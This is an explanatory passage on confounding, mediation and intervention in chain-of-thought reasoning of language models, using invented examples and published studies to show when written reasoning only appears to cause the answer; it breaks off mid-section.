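# Confounding and mediation in chain-of-thought reasoning: when written reasoning only appears to cause the answer

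## Causes, confounders and mediators in a model that reasons before it answers

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Whether this text explains how the model reached the answer, as readers easily assume, is a causal question. The reasoning may lead to the answer. Or something else (the question, a hint in the prompt, a belief formed while reading the prompt) may shape the reasoning and the answer separately, so that they match although neither depends on the other. Statisticians call the second case confounding. They use the term mediation when a cause affects an outcome through an intermediate step, as a question may affect an answer through the reasoning.

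A model asked "What is the sum of 625126 and 542611?" may add the digits column by column and then state the correct total, 1167737, without the column sums having produced it. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 500 six-digit additions to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023, and checked the steps and the totals separately. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached a correct total after incorrect steps in 64.8% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 74.4%. A common error was using the wrong digit. In a failed attempt at the sum above, GPT-3.5-Turbo added 5 and 6 in the hundreds column, where the digits are 1 and 6.

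A total computed from steps like that would nearly always be wrong, so most of these correct totals must have come from another source, probably the question itself. When the prompt asked for only the total, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 96.2% of the six-digit sums right, compared with 67.4% when it asked for steps too.

Both models are long out of date, and the percentages can't be applied to current ones. The transcripts without errors are harder to interpret. In 2.6% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's attempts, the steps and the total were both right, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the model took the total from the steps or computed it directly from the question and wrote the steps alongside.

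### Variables and arrows

Let Q stand for the prompt, R for the reasoning text, A for the answer and U for a confounder, a common cause of two of the others. A structural causal model consists of such variables, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a rule that produces each variable from its causes and some noise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, wrote the rules as equations with mutually independent noise terms. For a model that reasons before it answers they are:

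Q = f_Q(ε_Q)

R = f_R(Q, ε_R)

A = f_A(Q, R, ε_A)

Much of the noise in the last two lines comes from the model's random sampling of each token (a word or part of a word). In each equation, the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse, so overwriting A by hand would not change R.

If a factor missing from the list influences two variables, their noise terms are no longer independent. Pearl's remedy is to add the factor to the diagram as a variable, even if nobody can measure it. Here that variable is U, so the second equation becomes R = f_R(Q, U, ε_R) and the third becomes A = f_A(Q, R, U, ε_A).

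An arrow claims less than one might think. As Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains, it only allows for an influence, whose strength remains to be found out; the real assumptions are in the arrows somebody has left out. For a language model the order of writing settles some of this. Each token can depend on everything to its left, so Q can affect R and A, and R can affect A, but the printed answer cannot affect reasoning that came before it. (A total that the network has worked out internally before it writes any steps is a different variable from the total it prints later. It is a natural candidate for U.)

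The same structure appears as a probability in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), where s₁ to sₙ are the single steps that make up R:

P(a | q) ∝ ∫ P(a | s₁, …, sₙ, q) × ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, q) dS

The product is the probability of the reasoning steps, each generated from the question and the steps before it. The factor in front is the probability of the answer given the question and the steps, and the integral runs over all the reasoning the model might have written. The q in the front factor corresponds to the arrow Q → A. If the answer depended on the question only through the steps, that q would drop out and only the chain Q → R → A would remain.

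Bao and colleagues treat that bare chain as the ideal, on the view that a rational person who works through a hard problem draws the conclusion from the steps. A given model may not conform to it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) traced a set of features that matter for both reasoning and prediction and found effects of similar size on the two paths, which suggests that a model can use the same information either through its reasoning or by direct retrieval. Reasoning models complicate the diagram a little because they write a long exploratory stretch of thinking and then a more explicit explanation, both before the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) gives the thinking its own variable, but R can cover both stretches where the difference does not matter.

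### Chain, common cause and collider

A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries correlation depends on how the arrows meet at the variables in between, and on whether the analyst conditions on those variables. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases in which it has the same value.

In the chain Q → R → A, the question (Q) affects the answer (A) only through the reasoning steps (R). Different questions lead to different steps and therefore different answers, so Q and A are correlated. The correlation disappears among transcripts with identical steps.

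In the common-cause structure R ← Q → A, the question Q causes both the reasoning R and the answer A. Hard sums lead to wrong steps and wrong totals, while easy sums lead to right ones, so R and A are correlated even though neither causes the other. This correlation disappears across repeated attempts at the same sum, because Q is then fixed.

A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and conditioning on it can create an association between its causes instead of removing one. Suppose that errors in the steps (R) and the total (A) occur independently, and that a researcher keeps an archive K of every transcript with a mistake in either place, so that R → K ← A. R and A are unrelated across all the transcripts, but they are strongly related inside the archive, because any transcript there with correct steps must have a wrong total. In Pearl's example, two independent coin tosses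 become dependent once someone reports that at least one came up tails. This effect is called Berkson's paradox. Conditioning on something that the collider causes can also produce it.

| Pattern | Example | Do the end variables correlate if the middle one varies freely? | And if the analyst holds the middle one constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Q → R → A | Yes | No |
| Common cause | R ← Q → A | Yes | No |
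| Collider | R → K ← A | No | Yes |

The table assumes that the arrows shown are the only ones. It also illustrates why flawless transcripts are hard to interpret. Across a collection of them, R and A vary together, which could result from either R → A or R ← U → A. As Bao and colleagues note, different causal structures can generate exactly the same observations, and only an intervention can then distinguish them.

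### What an intervention removes

Every arrow on a directed path from R to A points toward A, and such paths carry any effect R has on A. A back-door path, such as R ← U → A, starts with an arrow into R. If it is open, it carries correlation that does not come from R affecting A. Pearl chose the name because the path enters the cause through the back door. The term is unrelated to backdoors in computer security.

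The expression do(R = r) means setting the reasoning to r from outside, whatever the model would have written. In the equations, the line R = f_R(Q, U, ε_R) goes and R = r takes its place. Nothing else changes. The diagram changes accordingly:

- Before: Q → R, U → R, R → A, Q → A, U → A
- After do(R = r): R → A, Q → A, U → A

Deleting the equation for R removes every arrow into R, including the first arrow of the back-door path. The directed path is intact because the arrow R → A belongs to the equation for A, which is unchanged. U still influences the answer but no longer influences the reasoning, so if the answer changes as r changes, the change is the effect of r.

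Pearl opens with an agricultural example from Cochran. Farmers fumigate soil against eelworms to raise their oat yields, and they insist on choosing which plots to treat. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which is correlated with this year's, so the treated plots differ from the others even before treatment. Assigning the treatment at random would delete the equation for the farmers' choice, but the farmers will not allow this. Researchers studying a language model do not face this obstacle, because they can replace the model's reasoning with other text and let the model continue to an answer.

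### Adjusting for a common cause without intervening

Often there are only transcripts to work with, and then the effect has to come from a calculation. Let U be the difficulty of the sum, and suppose that it is the only common cause. The probability of a difficulty, a piece of reasoning and an answer together is

P(u, r, a) = P(u) × P(r | u) × P(a | r, u)

The intervention deletes the rule that produces R, and with it the middle factor. Summing what is left over the values of u gives the back-door adjustment formula:

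P(A | do(R = r)) = Σ_u P(A | R = r, u) P(u)

For comparison, this is what plain conditioning computes:

P(A | R = r) = Σ_u P(A | R = r, u) P(u | R = r)

The raw and adjusted success rates after flawless steps differ only in how they weight easy and hard sums. Suppose half of all sums are easy, but easy sums supply 80% of the transcripts with flawless steps. The raw rate then gives easy sums a weight of 0.8, so the effect of easier questions looks like an effect of flawless steps. The adjusted rate gives easy sums a weight of 0.5, their share of all sums.

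Pearl's back-door criterion sets two conditions on the variables an analyst can adjust for in place of U. None of them may be a descendant of R, meaning something that R affects directly or through other variables, and together they must block every path between R and A that contains an arrow into R. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) explains that a good adjustment set blocks the spurious paths, leaves the directed paths alone and opens no new spurious ones. The second condition ensures that the spurious paths are blocked, and the first prevents two mistakes. Adjusting for the model's internal state after it has processed the steps would block the effect under study, and adjusting for membership of the archive of errors would condition on a collider, which can open a new spurious path.

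The formula is often hard to apply to reasoning text. It requires values of U, and if U is an unmeasured leaning inside the network, the path R ← U → A stays open. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) uses an unmeasured common cause to show where the back-door criterion fails. The formula also requires each r under study to occur with each u, since otherwise there are no data for estimating P(A | R = r, u). Column sums for 625126 and 542611 will hardly ever appear under a different question, so an analyst who takes Q as the common cause and the exact wording as R cannot average over questions. The analyst must describe the reasoning more coarsely, say as "steps right" or "steps wrong", which groups together texts that may well have different effects.

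The analyst has to draw the causal diagram before identifying confounders, and some of the diagram will rest on assumptions that the analyst cannot check against the transcripts. Correlation with both R and A is not enough to identify a confounder because, as Pearl points out, any variable on the causal path between them also correlates with both without confounding anything.

### One variable, two roles

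A variable is a confounder or a mediator relative to a question, and both roles can appear in the same diagram. Suppose the prompt contains a hint H, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a number with one digit wrong, which Bao and colleagues use. H may affect the reasoning R, and it may also affect the answer A directly. The arrows are H → R, H → A and R → A.

If the analyst wants to estimate the effect of the reasoning (R) on the answer (A), the hint (H) is a confounder. It opens the back-door path R ← H → A, so the analyst should hold H constant. If the analyst instead wants the effect of H on A, R is a mediator. The effect then includes an indirect path through the reasoning, H → R → A, and a direct effect, H → A, which bypasses it. Holding R constant is right for estimating the direct effect alone, but wrong for estimating the hint's total effect, because it removes everything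 the hint does by changing the reasoning.

The estimated direct effect of the hint H on the answer A also depends on how the analyst holds the reasoning R constant. Suppose a hidden variable U influences both R and A. R is then a collider on the path H → R ← U → A. Selecting transcripts that happen to contain the same reasoning opens this path and mixes U's influence into the estimate. Writing the same reasoning into every transcript, do(R = r), keeps the path closed because it removes both arrows into R.

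Bao and colleagues use a separate test for each causal question. In one, they alter the reasoning (R) and hold the instruction (Q) constant as a possible confounder. In the other, they alter Q and hold R constant to test whether Q itself affects the answer (A). They loosely describe the direct arrow from Q to A as a spurious correlation, but an answer that changes when only the instruction changes shows a real effect of the instruction. The correlation between R and A can be spurious if it arises because Q acts on both.

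Pearl's front-door criterion gives conditions under which measuring a mediator makes it possible to calculate a cause's effect on an outcome, even when the confounder is unobserved. His example is the effect of smoking on lung cancer through tar in the lungs. One condition is that the mediator must intercept every directed path from cause to outcome. Reasoning text fails this condition as a mediator between Q and A whenever the question also affects the answer directly. Some writers use "front-door" more loosely for any directed path through a mediator, and so call Q → R → A the front-door path from question to answer.

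## How a shared cause produces a false effect, and where one can arise in a language model

Bao and colleagues suspected that the models they tested sometimes explain an answer instead of reasoning their way to it. In those cases, the model would already have a latent belief about the answer and write steps that fit it. This belief would cause both the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning can appear to affect the answer even when it doesn't.

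### An invented example

In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 transcripts in which it solves problems step by step. In half of them, it already leans towards the right answer before it writes anything (U). With this leaning, it writes sound reasoning 80% of the time and answers correctly 90% of the time. Without it, those rates are 20% and 30%. The rates of correct answers are the same regardless of what the model writes, so by construction the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

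An analyst who can't see the leaning sorts the transcripts by whether their reasoning is sound. The answer is correct in 390 of the 500 transcripts with sound reasoning (78%) and in 210 of the 500 with unsound reasoning (42%), so sound reasoning seems to raise accuracy by 36 percentage points.

| Does the model favour the right answer? | Reasoning | Transcripts | Correct answers if reasoning has no effect | Correct answers if sound reasoning adds 20 points |
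|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Sound | 400 | 360 | 360 |
| Yes | Unsound | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| No | Sound | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| No | Unsound | 400 | 120 | 120 |

The gap arises because four fifths of the transcripts with sound reasoning also have the favourable leaning, compared with one fifth of those with unsound reasoning. If the analyst puts sound reasoning into all 1,000 transcripts, the half with the favourable leaning are answered correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30%, so 60% of all the answers are correct. Putting unsound reasoning into all of them also gives 60%.

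The last column of the table shows a model whose reasoning does help. Sound reasoning raises its success rate from 70% to 90% when the model has the leaning, and from 30% to 50% when it doesn't. Sorting the transcripts by whether the reasoning is sound gives success rates of 82% and 38%, a gap of 44 points. Setting the reasoning from outside gives 70% and 50%, which is the true effect of 20 points. The other 24 points are confounding, and collecting more transcripts would not remove them, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the 44-point gap more precise.

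### The size of the bias

Let R be 1 for sound reasoning and 0 for unsound, and let U be 1 when the model favours the right answer. In both versions of the example the two contributions simply add up:

P(A correct | R, U) = a + bR + cU

The gap between the two groups of transcripts is then

b + c × [P(U = 1 | R = 1) − P(U = 1 | R = 0)]

Here b is the effect of the reasoning, and the rest of the formula, after the plus sign, is the bias. The bias is the leaning's influence on the answer multiplied by the bracket, which is how much more common the leaning is among transcripts with sound reasoning. The bracket is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in both versions. The leaning's influence is 60 points in the first version and 40 in the second, so the bias is 36 points in the first and 24 in the second.

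The bias can also be negative. Suppose the model reasons more carefully when it has no favourable leaning, and writes sound reasoning 20% of the time with the leaning and 80% without. The bracket becomes −0.6 and the gap becomes 20 − 24 = −4 points, so reasoning that helps by 20 points looks slightly harmful.

The formula assumes that sound reasoning has the same effect with and without the leaning, which may not hold in real models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered models' reasoning and found that the models still reached the correct answer on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they followed the written chain even when it was wrong. If b varies with U in this way, the first term of the gap becomes the average effect among transcripts with sound reasoning, which may differ from the average over all transcripts.

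A gap like the invented one also appears in trained models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained networks the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on synthetic school arithmetic in which a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, valid reasoning and correct answers nearly always occurred together. When the training data instead paired each problem with the reasoning from an unrelated one, the resulting models still answered 82% of such problems correctly without ever writing a valid chain. Networks of this kind evidently don't need valid steps to get the answer, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the steps produced it. The result also doesn't show that the normally trained models ignored their steps, because the swapped data produced different models, and a network that writes an invalid chain may still do useful computation internally.

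### What happens when the prompt is fixed

In the invented example, the leaning varies from one transcript to the next. A language model has few possible sources of such variation because of how it produces text.

A reasoning model, as *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes it, produces first its reasoning and then its answer one token at a time, each from the whole text so far. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, divide each of these steps further. A neural network turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler then draws one token using random noise. The noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step. They call language models stateless, meaning that the model has no memory apart from the text. (Software usually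 stores intermediate results to save time, but the network would compute the same results again from the same text.)

Now fix the weights, the sampling settings and the full prompt q. The probability that the model writes the reasoning r and then the answer a is

P(r, a | q) = P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Conditioning on R = r means dividing by P(r | q), which leaves P(a | q, r). Intervening changes only the first factor: all the probability of R goes to the chosen text, as in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026), and the factor becomes 1. The second is again P(a | q, r). So for any complete text r that the model could write after q,

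P(A | Q = q, do(R = r)) = P(A | Q = q, R = r)

The argument depends on the independent noise. The factorisation alone would not establish this, because any two variables have one. The sampler has no hidden variable that influences both the draws that make up the reasoning and the draws that make up the answer. If it did, seeing r would reveal something about that variable, and P(a | q, r) would include this information, whereas writing r in from outside would reveal nothing about it.

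A belief that the network forms while reading the prompt, such as a total worked out before the first step, is a function of the prompt, so it is the same in every sample from that prompt. It therefore can't make good steps and good answers occur together in some samples and not in others. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) makes a related assumption in its causal diagram, where the preceding text fully determines part of the network's hidden state.

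The prompt and the tokens so far determine any belief the model forms partway through its reasoning, so the prompt and the complete text r determine it too. If two samples from one prompt lead to different beliefs, the sampled tokens must have caused the difference, because sampling is the only source of randomness. The invented example can therefore only describe a collection of different prompts, half of which give the model a favourable leaning. The 36-point gap would disappear among samples from any one of those prompts.

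In practice, conditioning on a complete text and intervening to set it are the same operation, because both consist of giving the network q and r and sampling the answer. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* relies on this when it treats a chain that leads to the correct answer as equivalent to a probability of 1 under do(R = r). The same is true of the opening of the reasoning, since only the fixed prompt comes before it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the start of the reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written the hint itself. Because the query stays the same, the experimenters can attribute a change in the answers to the inserted text.

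The identity doesn't show why a text has its effect. More text also gives the network more computation, and changing the words changes the internal states that the network computes over them. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) makes this point about the classic prompting results, in which scores improve with written steps but the improvement could come from the visible text, the extra computation or the hidden states.

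The identity also does not settle what would have happened in one particular run. Chatzi and colleagues use the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue is an intervention, which gives a distribution of continuations. What the model would have written in that same run if it had chosen purple is a counterfactual question, and the answer depends on the noise in that run. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator to reuse the noise. They still have to assume a rule for how noise selects a token, because different rules can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals.

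### Related statements and objections

The identity follows from how sampling works, so disputing it would mean disputing the premises. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a closely related example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model is trained on records of the expert's choices and their outcomes. If the model is given the prize's location, conditioning on a choice gives the same prediction as intervening to set that choice. The fixed prompt in the identity above plays the same role as the prize's location here.

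When the prize's location is hidden, a model that picks a box at random still predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because every box opened in the records did. The correct probability is one half. The model treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

They extend this to language, and here they seem to contradict the identity. Let θ stand for whatever human writers knew or intended that the model can't see. A user supplies the first word, the model writes the second, and the user supplies the third. The model's own word is no evidence about θ, so the prediction of the fourth word should treat it as an intervention:

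P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ≠ P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)

These probabilities describe the process that produced the human text, in which θ was a real common cause. The identity describes the trained model, which gives the same probabilities for the fourth word no matter who wrote the second. Ortega and colleagues note that a plain sequence predictor treats actions and observations alike, as symbols. They regard this as a defect in a system that has to act, but it is also why conditioning and intervening agree for the sampler.

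A false effect in the training text can become a real one in the model. Suppose people who were sure of an answer wrote confident steps and a firm conclusion, but the steps did not influence the conclusion. A model trained on their writing learns that firm conclusions follow confident steps. If it then happens to sample confident steps, those steps make it more likely to write a firm conclusion. Ortega and colleagues saw this kind of influence in a simulation with five slot machines. A model that treated its own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and it often settled on the wrong machine.

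In *A Tale of Two Structures*, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) raise a similar concern about human text. In their hypothetical diagram, a writer has a context c in mind, which influences both the beginning of a text (the prefix) and its continuation. The prefix also influences the continuation. They say that a prompt calls for the back-door adjustment formula, which weights each context by P(c), but that a language model learns plain conditioning, which weights it by P(c | prefix). They offer this as one possible reason why machine text may differ statistically from human text. The identity still holds, because c was a variable in the writer and isn't one in the sampler. Training has already built the weights P(c | prefix) into the function that gives the next token.

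*CausalFlip* (2026) goes further and calls chain of thought "essentially correlational instead of causal", on the grounds that the model draws each step from a conditional distribution given the question and the earlier steps. The derivation above reaches the opposite conclusion from the same premise only because it addresses a different question. *CausalFlip* tests whether the reasoning follows the causal structure of the problem or relies on misleading similarities of wording, and reasoning that relies on them can still determine the answer.

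The definition in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the identity. They define the effect of earlier steps as the difference between the result of setting them and the result of observing them, given the question and instruction. They also assume no confounding given both, and under that assumption, as normally understood, the difference is zero. An effect would normally be a difference between two settings of the steps, such as sound and unsound. In practice, their scores come from asking a language model to rate each step's impact out of 100, not from the formula.

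### Where confounding can return

The identity requires one fixed prompt, the complete reasoning text and all the samples. Many analyses of reasoning lack at least one of these.

When an analyst pools samples from different prompts, anything that varies between the prompts can act as U, most obviously difficulty. In an analysis of 28,584 continuations, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* attributes 98.8% of the explained deviance (the variation in outcomes that its statistical model accounted for) to task difficulty and 0.8% to how the experimenters had altered the reasoning. An analyst who ignores such a large factor can easily mistake its effect for an effect of the text. The remedy is to compare samples within each prompt first, then average over prompts.

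The prompt includes everything the model receives as input. If a provider alternates between two sets of hidden instructions, the model may receive different prompts from two users who type the same question. The instructions then influence both the reasoning and the answer. So does the model version, if the provider switches between two versions without telling users.

The identity concerns the whole of r, but researchers usually ask about a part or property of it, such as a single step or its length. The rest of the text then varies and can confound the comparison. If U in the invented example is instead whether the first line of the reasoning is right, and R is whether a later line is sound, the same 36-point gap appears among samples from a single prompt, although the later line has no effect on the answer. Holding the earlier text constant removes the gap. *Correlation or Causation*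 holds a reasoning model's exploratory thinking constant when it tests whether the explanation that follows affects the answer.

Nobody can change a property such as soundness or tone without also changing words. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls any such change a compound treatment, because it combines the property with the wording that expresses it. "The effect of a confident tone" then has no single value, since there are many ways to sound confident and they may affect the answer differently. A researcher can define the change more narrowly, try many wordings and check that the effect is stable, or state the conditions under which an average over wordings is meaningful. *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) uses such an average, dividing an action into two parts and averaging over the second to estimate the effect of the first. In *Causal Effect Estimation with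 Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found significant bias in naive estimates of a textual feature's effect, because the same text also carries other information relevant to the outcome. They correct for this by statistically removing that information before estimating the effect.

**Hidden or summarised reasoning.** Suppose a system reasons in a text R but shows its users only a summary S. R causes both the summary and the answer A (R → S and R → A). The summary may match the answer perfectly, but rewriting it would not change the answer, because there is no arrow from S to A. Some systems have no complete text to show. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) study methods that replace written steps with internal ones, and intervene directly on those internal steps.

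**Selection after sampling.** The identity applies to everything the model produces from a prompt. If someone keeps only the samples that passed a check on their reasoning and answer, the check is a collider, and R and A can be associated in the remaining samples even if R has no effect on A.

### Texts the model would not write

The identity holds for texts that the model could write after the prompt. Statisticians call this condition positivity, or overlap, the term Fu and colleagues use. It requires each value of the cause being compared to have a probability above zero in the circumstances under study. Conditioning on r means dividing by P(r | q), so if that probability is zero, the result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. No archive of transcripts would contain an example of such a text either.

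Language models assign zero probability to some texts. Chatzi and colleagues note that many systems avoid very unlikely tokens by sampling only from the k most likely ones, or from a set of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. Every other token gets a probability of exactly zero, and so does any text that includes one.

Mathematical treatments of language models use definitions to handle impossible texts, meaning those with probability zero. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) defines the distribution of completions only for beginnings with positive probability. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) assumes by convention that after an impossible beginning the text ends at once, with probability 1. This keeps the formulas valid, but it doesn't predict what a network will do. If a researcher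 supplies an impossible beginning, the network computes next-token probabilities as usual and continues the text. So the intervention has a result even when the conditional probability is undefined or set only by convention.

Very small probabilities also cause a practical problem. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of one half, the whole text would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Even an ordinary piece of reasoning will therefore almost never occur twice, so researchers can't estimate P(A | q, r) by waiting for r to come up again. If the model wrote the reasoning, they can instead save the text, give it back to the model with the same prompt and sample many answers. These follow the same distribution as the answers the model would have given after writing r itself.

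The researcher can do the same with text from outside the model, such as a derivation with altered digits, and will measure a real effect of that text on the answer. But there are no natural cases to compare it with, and the effect may differ from that of the reasoning the model normally writes. For example, a model that ignores an altered digit, perhaps because it detects the error, may still depend on the digits it writes itself.

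## What comparisons of reasoning traces can show

Many studies of reasoning are observational, meaning that researchers measure the reasoning without changing it. They collect thousands of traces, the reasoning texts models have written, and measure a feature of each one, such as its length, the share of it spent checking earlier work, or the number of abandoned attempts. Then they test whether that feature correlates with correct answers. Question difficulty can confound the results. Hard questions lead to longer traces and more wrong answers, so long traces would correlate with wrong answers even if length had no effect.

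In raw comparisons, wrong traces are often longer than correct ones. In *U-Space* (2026), which pooled three models, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one across four benchmarks.

### A reversal caused by difficulty

In this invented example, a model writes 100 traces on easy questions and 100 on hard ones.

| Questions | Short traces | Correct | Long traces | Correct |
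|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Hard | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

Short traces score 20 points higher overall, but long traces score 10 points higher on both easy and hard questions. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because 80% of the short traces come from easy questions and 80% of the long traces come from hard ones.

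If difficulty is the only common cause, the back-door adjustment formula gives an accuracy of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% for short traces and 65% for long ones. A developer who saw only the pooled figures might force every trace to be short and expect 70% accuracy, but accuracy would fall from 60% to 55%.

Pooled figures can't rule out an effect of length either. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a small model that checks claims against documents and was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. The paper states that length is not causal, because longer chains go with harder cases. Difficulty may well explain this pattern, but it also explains the pooled gap in the table above, even though length does have an effect there.

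Difficulty still varies among questions with the same label, such as "easy" or "hard". Analysts therefore often sample the model many times on each question, subtract the question's average trace length from the length of each trace, do the same for correctness, and correlate what is left. This controls for every fixed property of the question, including unmeasured ones.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that when people solved visual puzzles, successful attempts took longer than failed ones on the same puzzle (a difference of 0.24 on a logarithmic scale). Across puzzles, longer times went with less success (a slope of −0.54), because people solved the easier puzzles both faster and more often. These opposite trends nearly cancelled out, so the raw data showed almost no link between time and success.

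Language models showed a similar reversal on a test of relational reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Each model made only five to eight errors, and the direction changed again when Wang analysed the models together with the human data. The dataset also had only one trace per model and question, so Wang compared different models rather than repeated attempts by one model.

### Comparing traces of the same question

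Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 traces per question from each of four open reasoning models. They then compared the shortest, the longest and a random trace for each question. These are the average accuracies on three mathematics competitions:

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
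| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Since every row compares traces of the same questions, difficulty can't explain these gaps. Each competition had only 30 problems, though, so one problem is worth more than three points in its score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the shortest trace had little or no advantage over a random one for some models. R1-670B, for example, scored 75.8% with the shortest trace and 76.2% with a random one. Hassid and colleagues found that harder questions needed longer reasoning, even though shorter traces did better on any given question.

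Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, made the same kind of comparison with more features. They took 300 competition problems from the HARP dataset, along with GPQA-Diamond, and generated 16 traces per question from each of ten models. They subtracted each question's average and dropped questions that a model always or never got right, since these can't show what separates right from wrong answers. A second statistical model, with a separate baseline for each question, gave similar results.

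Shorter traces and a smaller share of text spent reviewing earlier steps were both associated with correct answers in most of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where more review was associated with higher accuracy. The most consistent predictor was the failed-step fraction, the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts. A lower fraction was associated with higher accuracy in all ten models on both datasets.

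Even in these comparisons, the text was not the only thing that varied. For most models, Feng and colleagues mixed four sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of each token is. Temperature could affect both the length of a trace and its accuracy, which would make it a confounder even among traces for the same question. But temperature can't explain the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allowed only one temperature and still showed the link with abandoned steps.

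A single correlation can also hide how accuracy varies with trace length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each trace's length relative to the correct traces for the same question. Accuracy varied little with length on questions the model found easy or nearly impossible. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct trace, and fell as traces got shorter or longer than that.

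### Confounding by the rest of the text

Two traces of the same question differ in much more than length. Suppose a model misreads a condition in its second line. The misreading leads to a wrong answer and to contradictions that the model spends several paragraphs trying to resolve. Cutting some of those paragraphs might not correct the answer. The path length ← misreading → A stays open even when the question is fixed, because the rest of the text still varies.

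Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to hold more of the text constant. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter traces with ones at least 1.5 times as long. They kept only pairs that a language model judged to follow the same plan. In the raw samples from one model, Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy correlated at −0.252. The relation almost disappeared between traces with the same plan.

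Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace of each pair was only half a point less accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the longer trace was about two points more accurate. A second judge from another company repeated the check and got similar results. Wang and Reid conclude that longer traces tend to come from attempts that were already going badly.

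Because the judge identifies the plan from the finished text, holding the plan constant can exclude pairs in which the longer trace used its extra length to replace a bad plan with a better one. The near-zero result therefore applies to extra words spent on one plan, and doesn't cover anything a model gains by having room to change plans.

Wang and Reid then ran an intervention. They had models rewrite traces in concise and wordy versions with the same calculations, and masked the numbers before asking for an answer. The wordy versions usually helped by 1 to 4 points. Padding the concise version with fluent but irrelevant text brought little or no gain, so the extra tokens alone don't seem to explain the improvement.

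The way researchers measure a feature can also create a correlation. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) labelled nine behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 models. In the pooled text-only results, accuracy was 99.6% when a trace's expressed confidence matched the strength of its reasoning and 20.0% when it did not. Traces that expressed uncertainty were 13.9 percentage points less accurate than those that did not.

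They then compared eight traces per question on 250 mathematics problems, using two versions of Qwen3-4B. In the version trained to reason at length, the gap for well-matched confidence shrank to 31 points and the penalty for expressing uncertainty vanished. In the ordinary version, the gap shrank to 52 points and the penalty was 9 points. We would expect this if hard questions cause both doubt and errors, but the pooled results also covered other models and other kinds of question, which could explain some of the difference.

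The remaining gap for confidence is hard to interpret because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it assigned the labels. This may have made it more likely to label a trace overconfident when the trace's answer was wrong. If so, correctness influenced the label, and comparing traces of the same question would not remove that influence. Nyandwi and colleagues describe their gaps as associations, not effects. They also prompted models towards some of the behaviours, and the results fitted the ranking, but they call for more controlled training studies.

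### Choosing traces and changing them

Feng and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether their correlations were causal. In the first, they sampled 64 traces per question and kept the one that ranked best on a given feature. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, keeping the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over choosing a trace at random.

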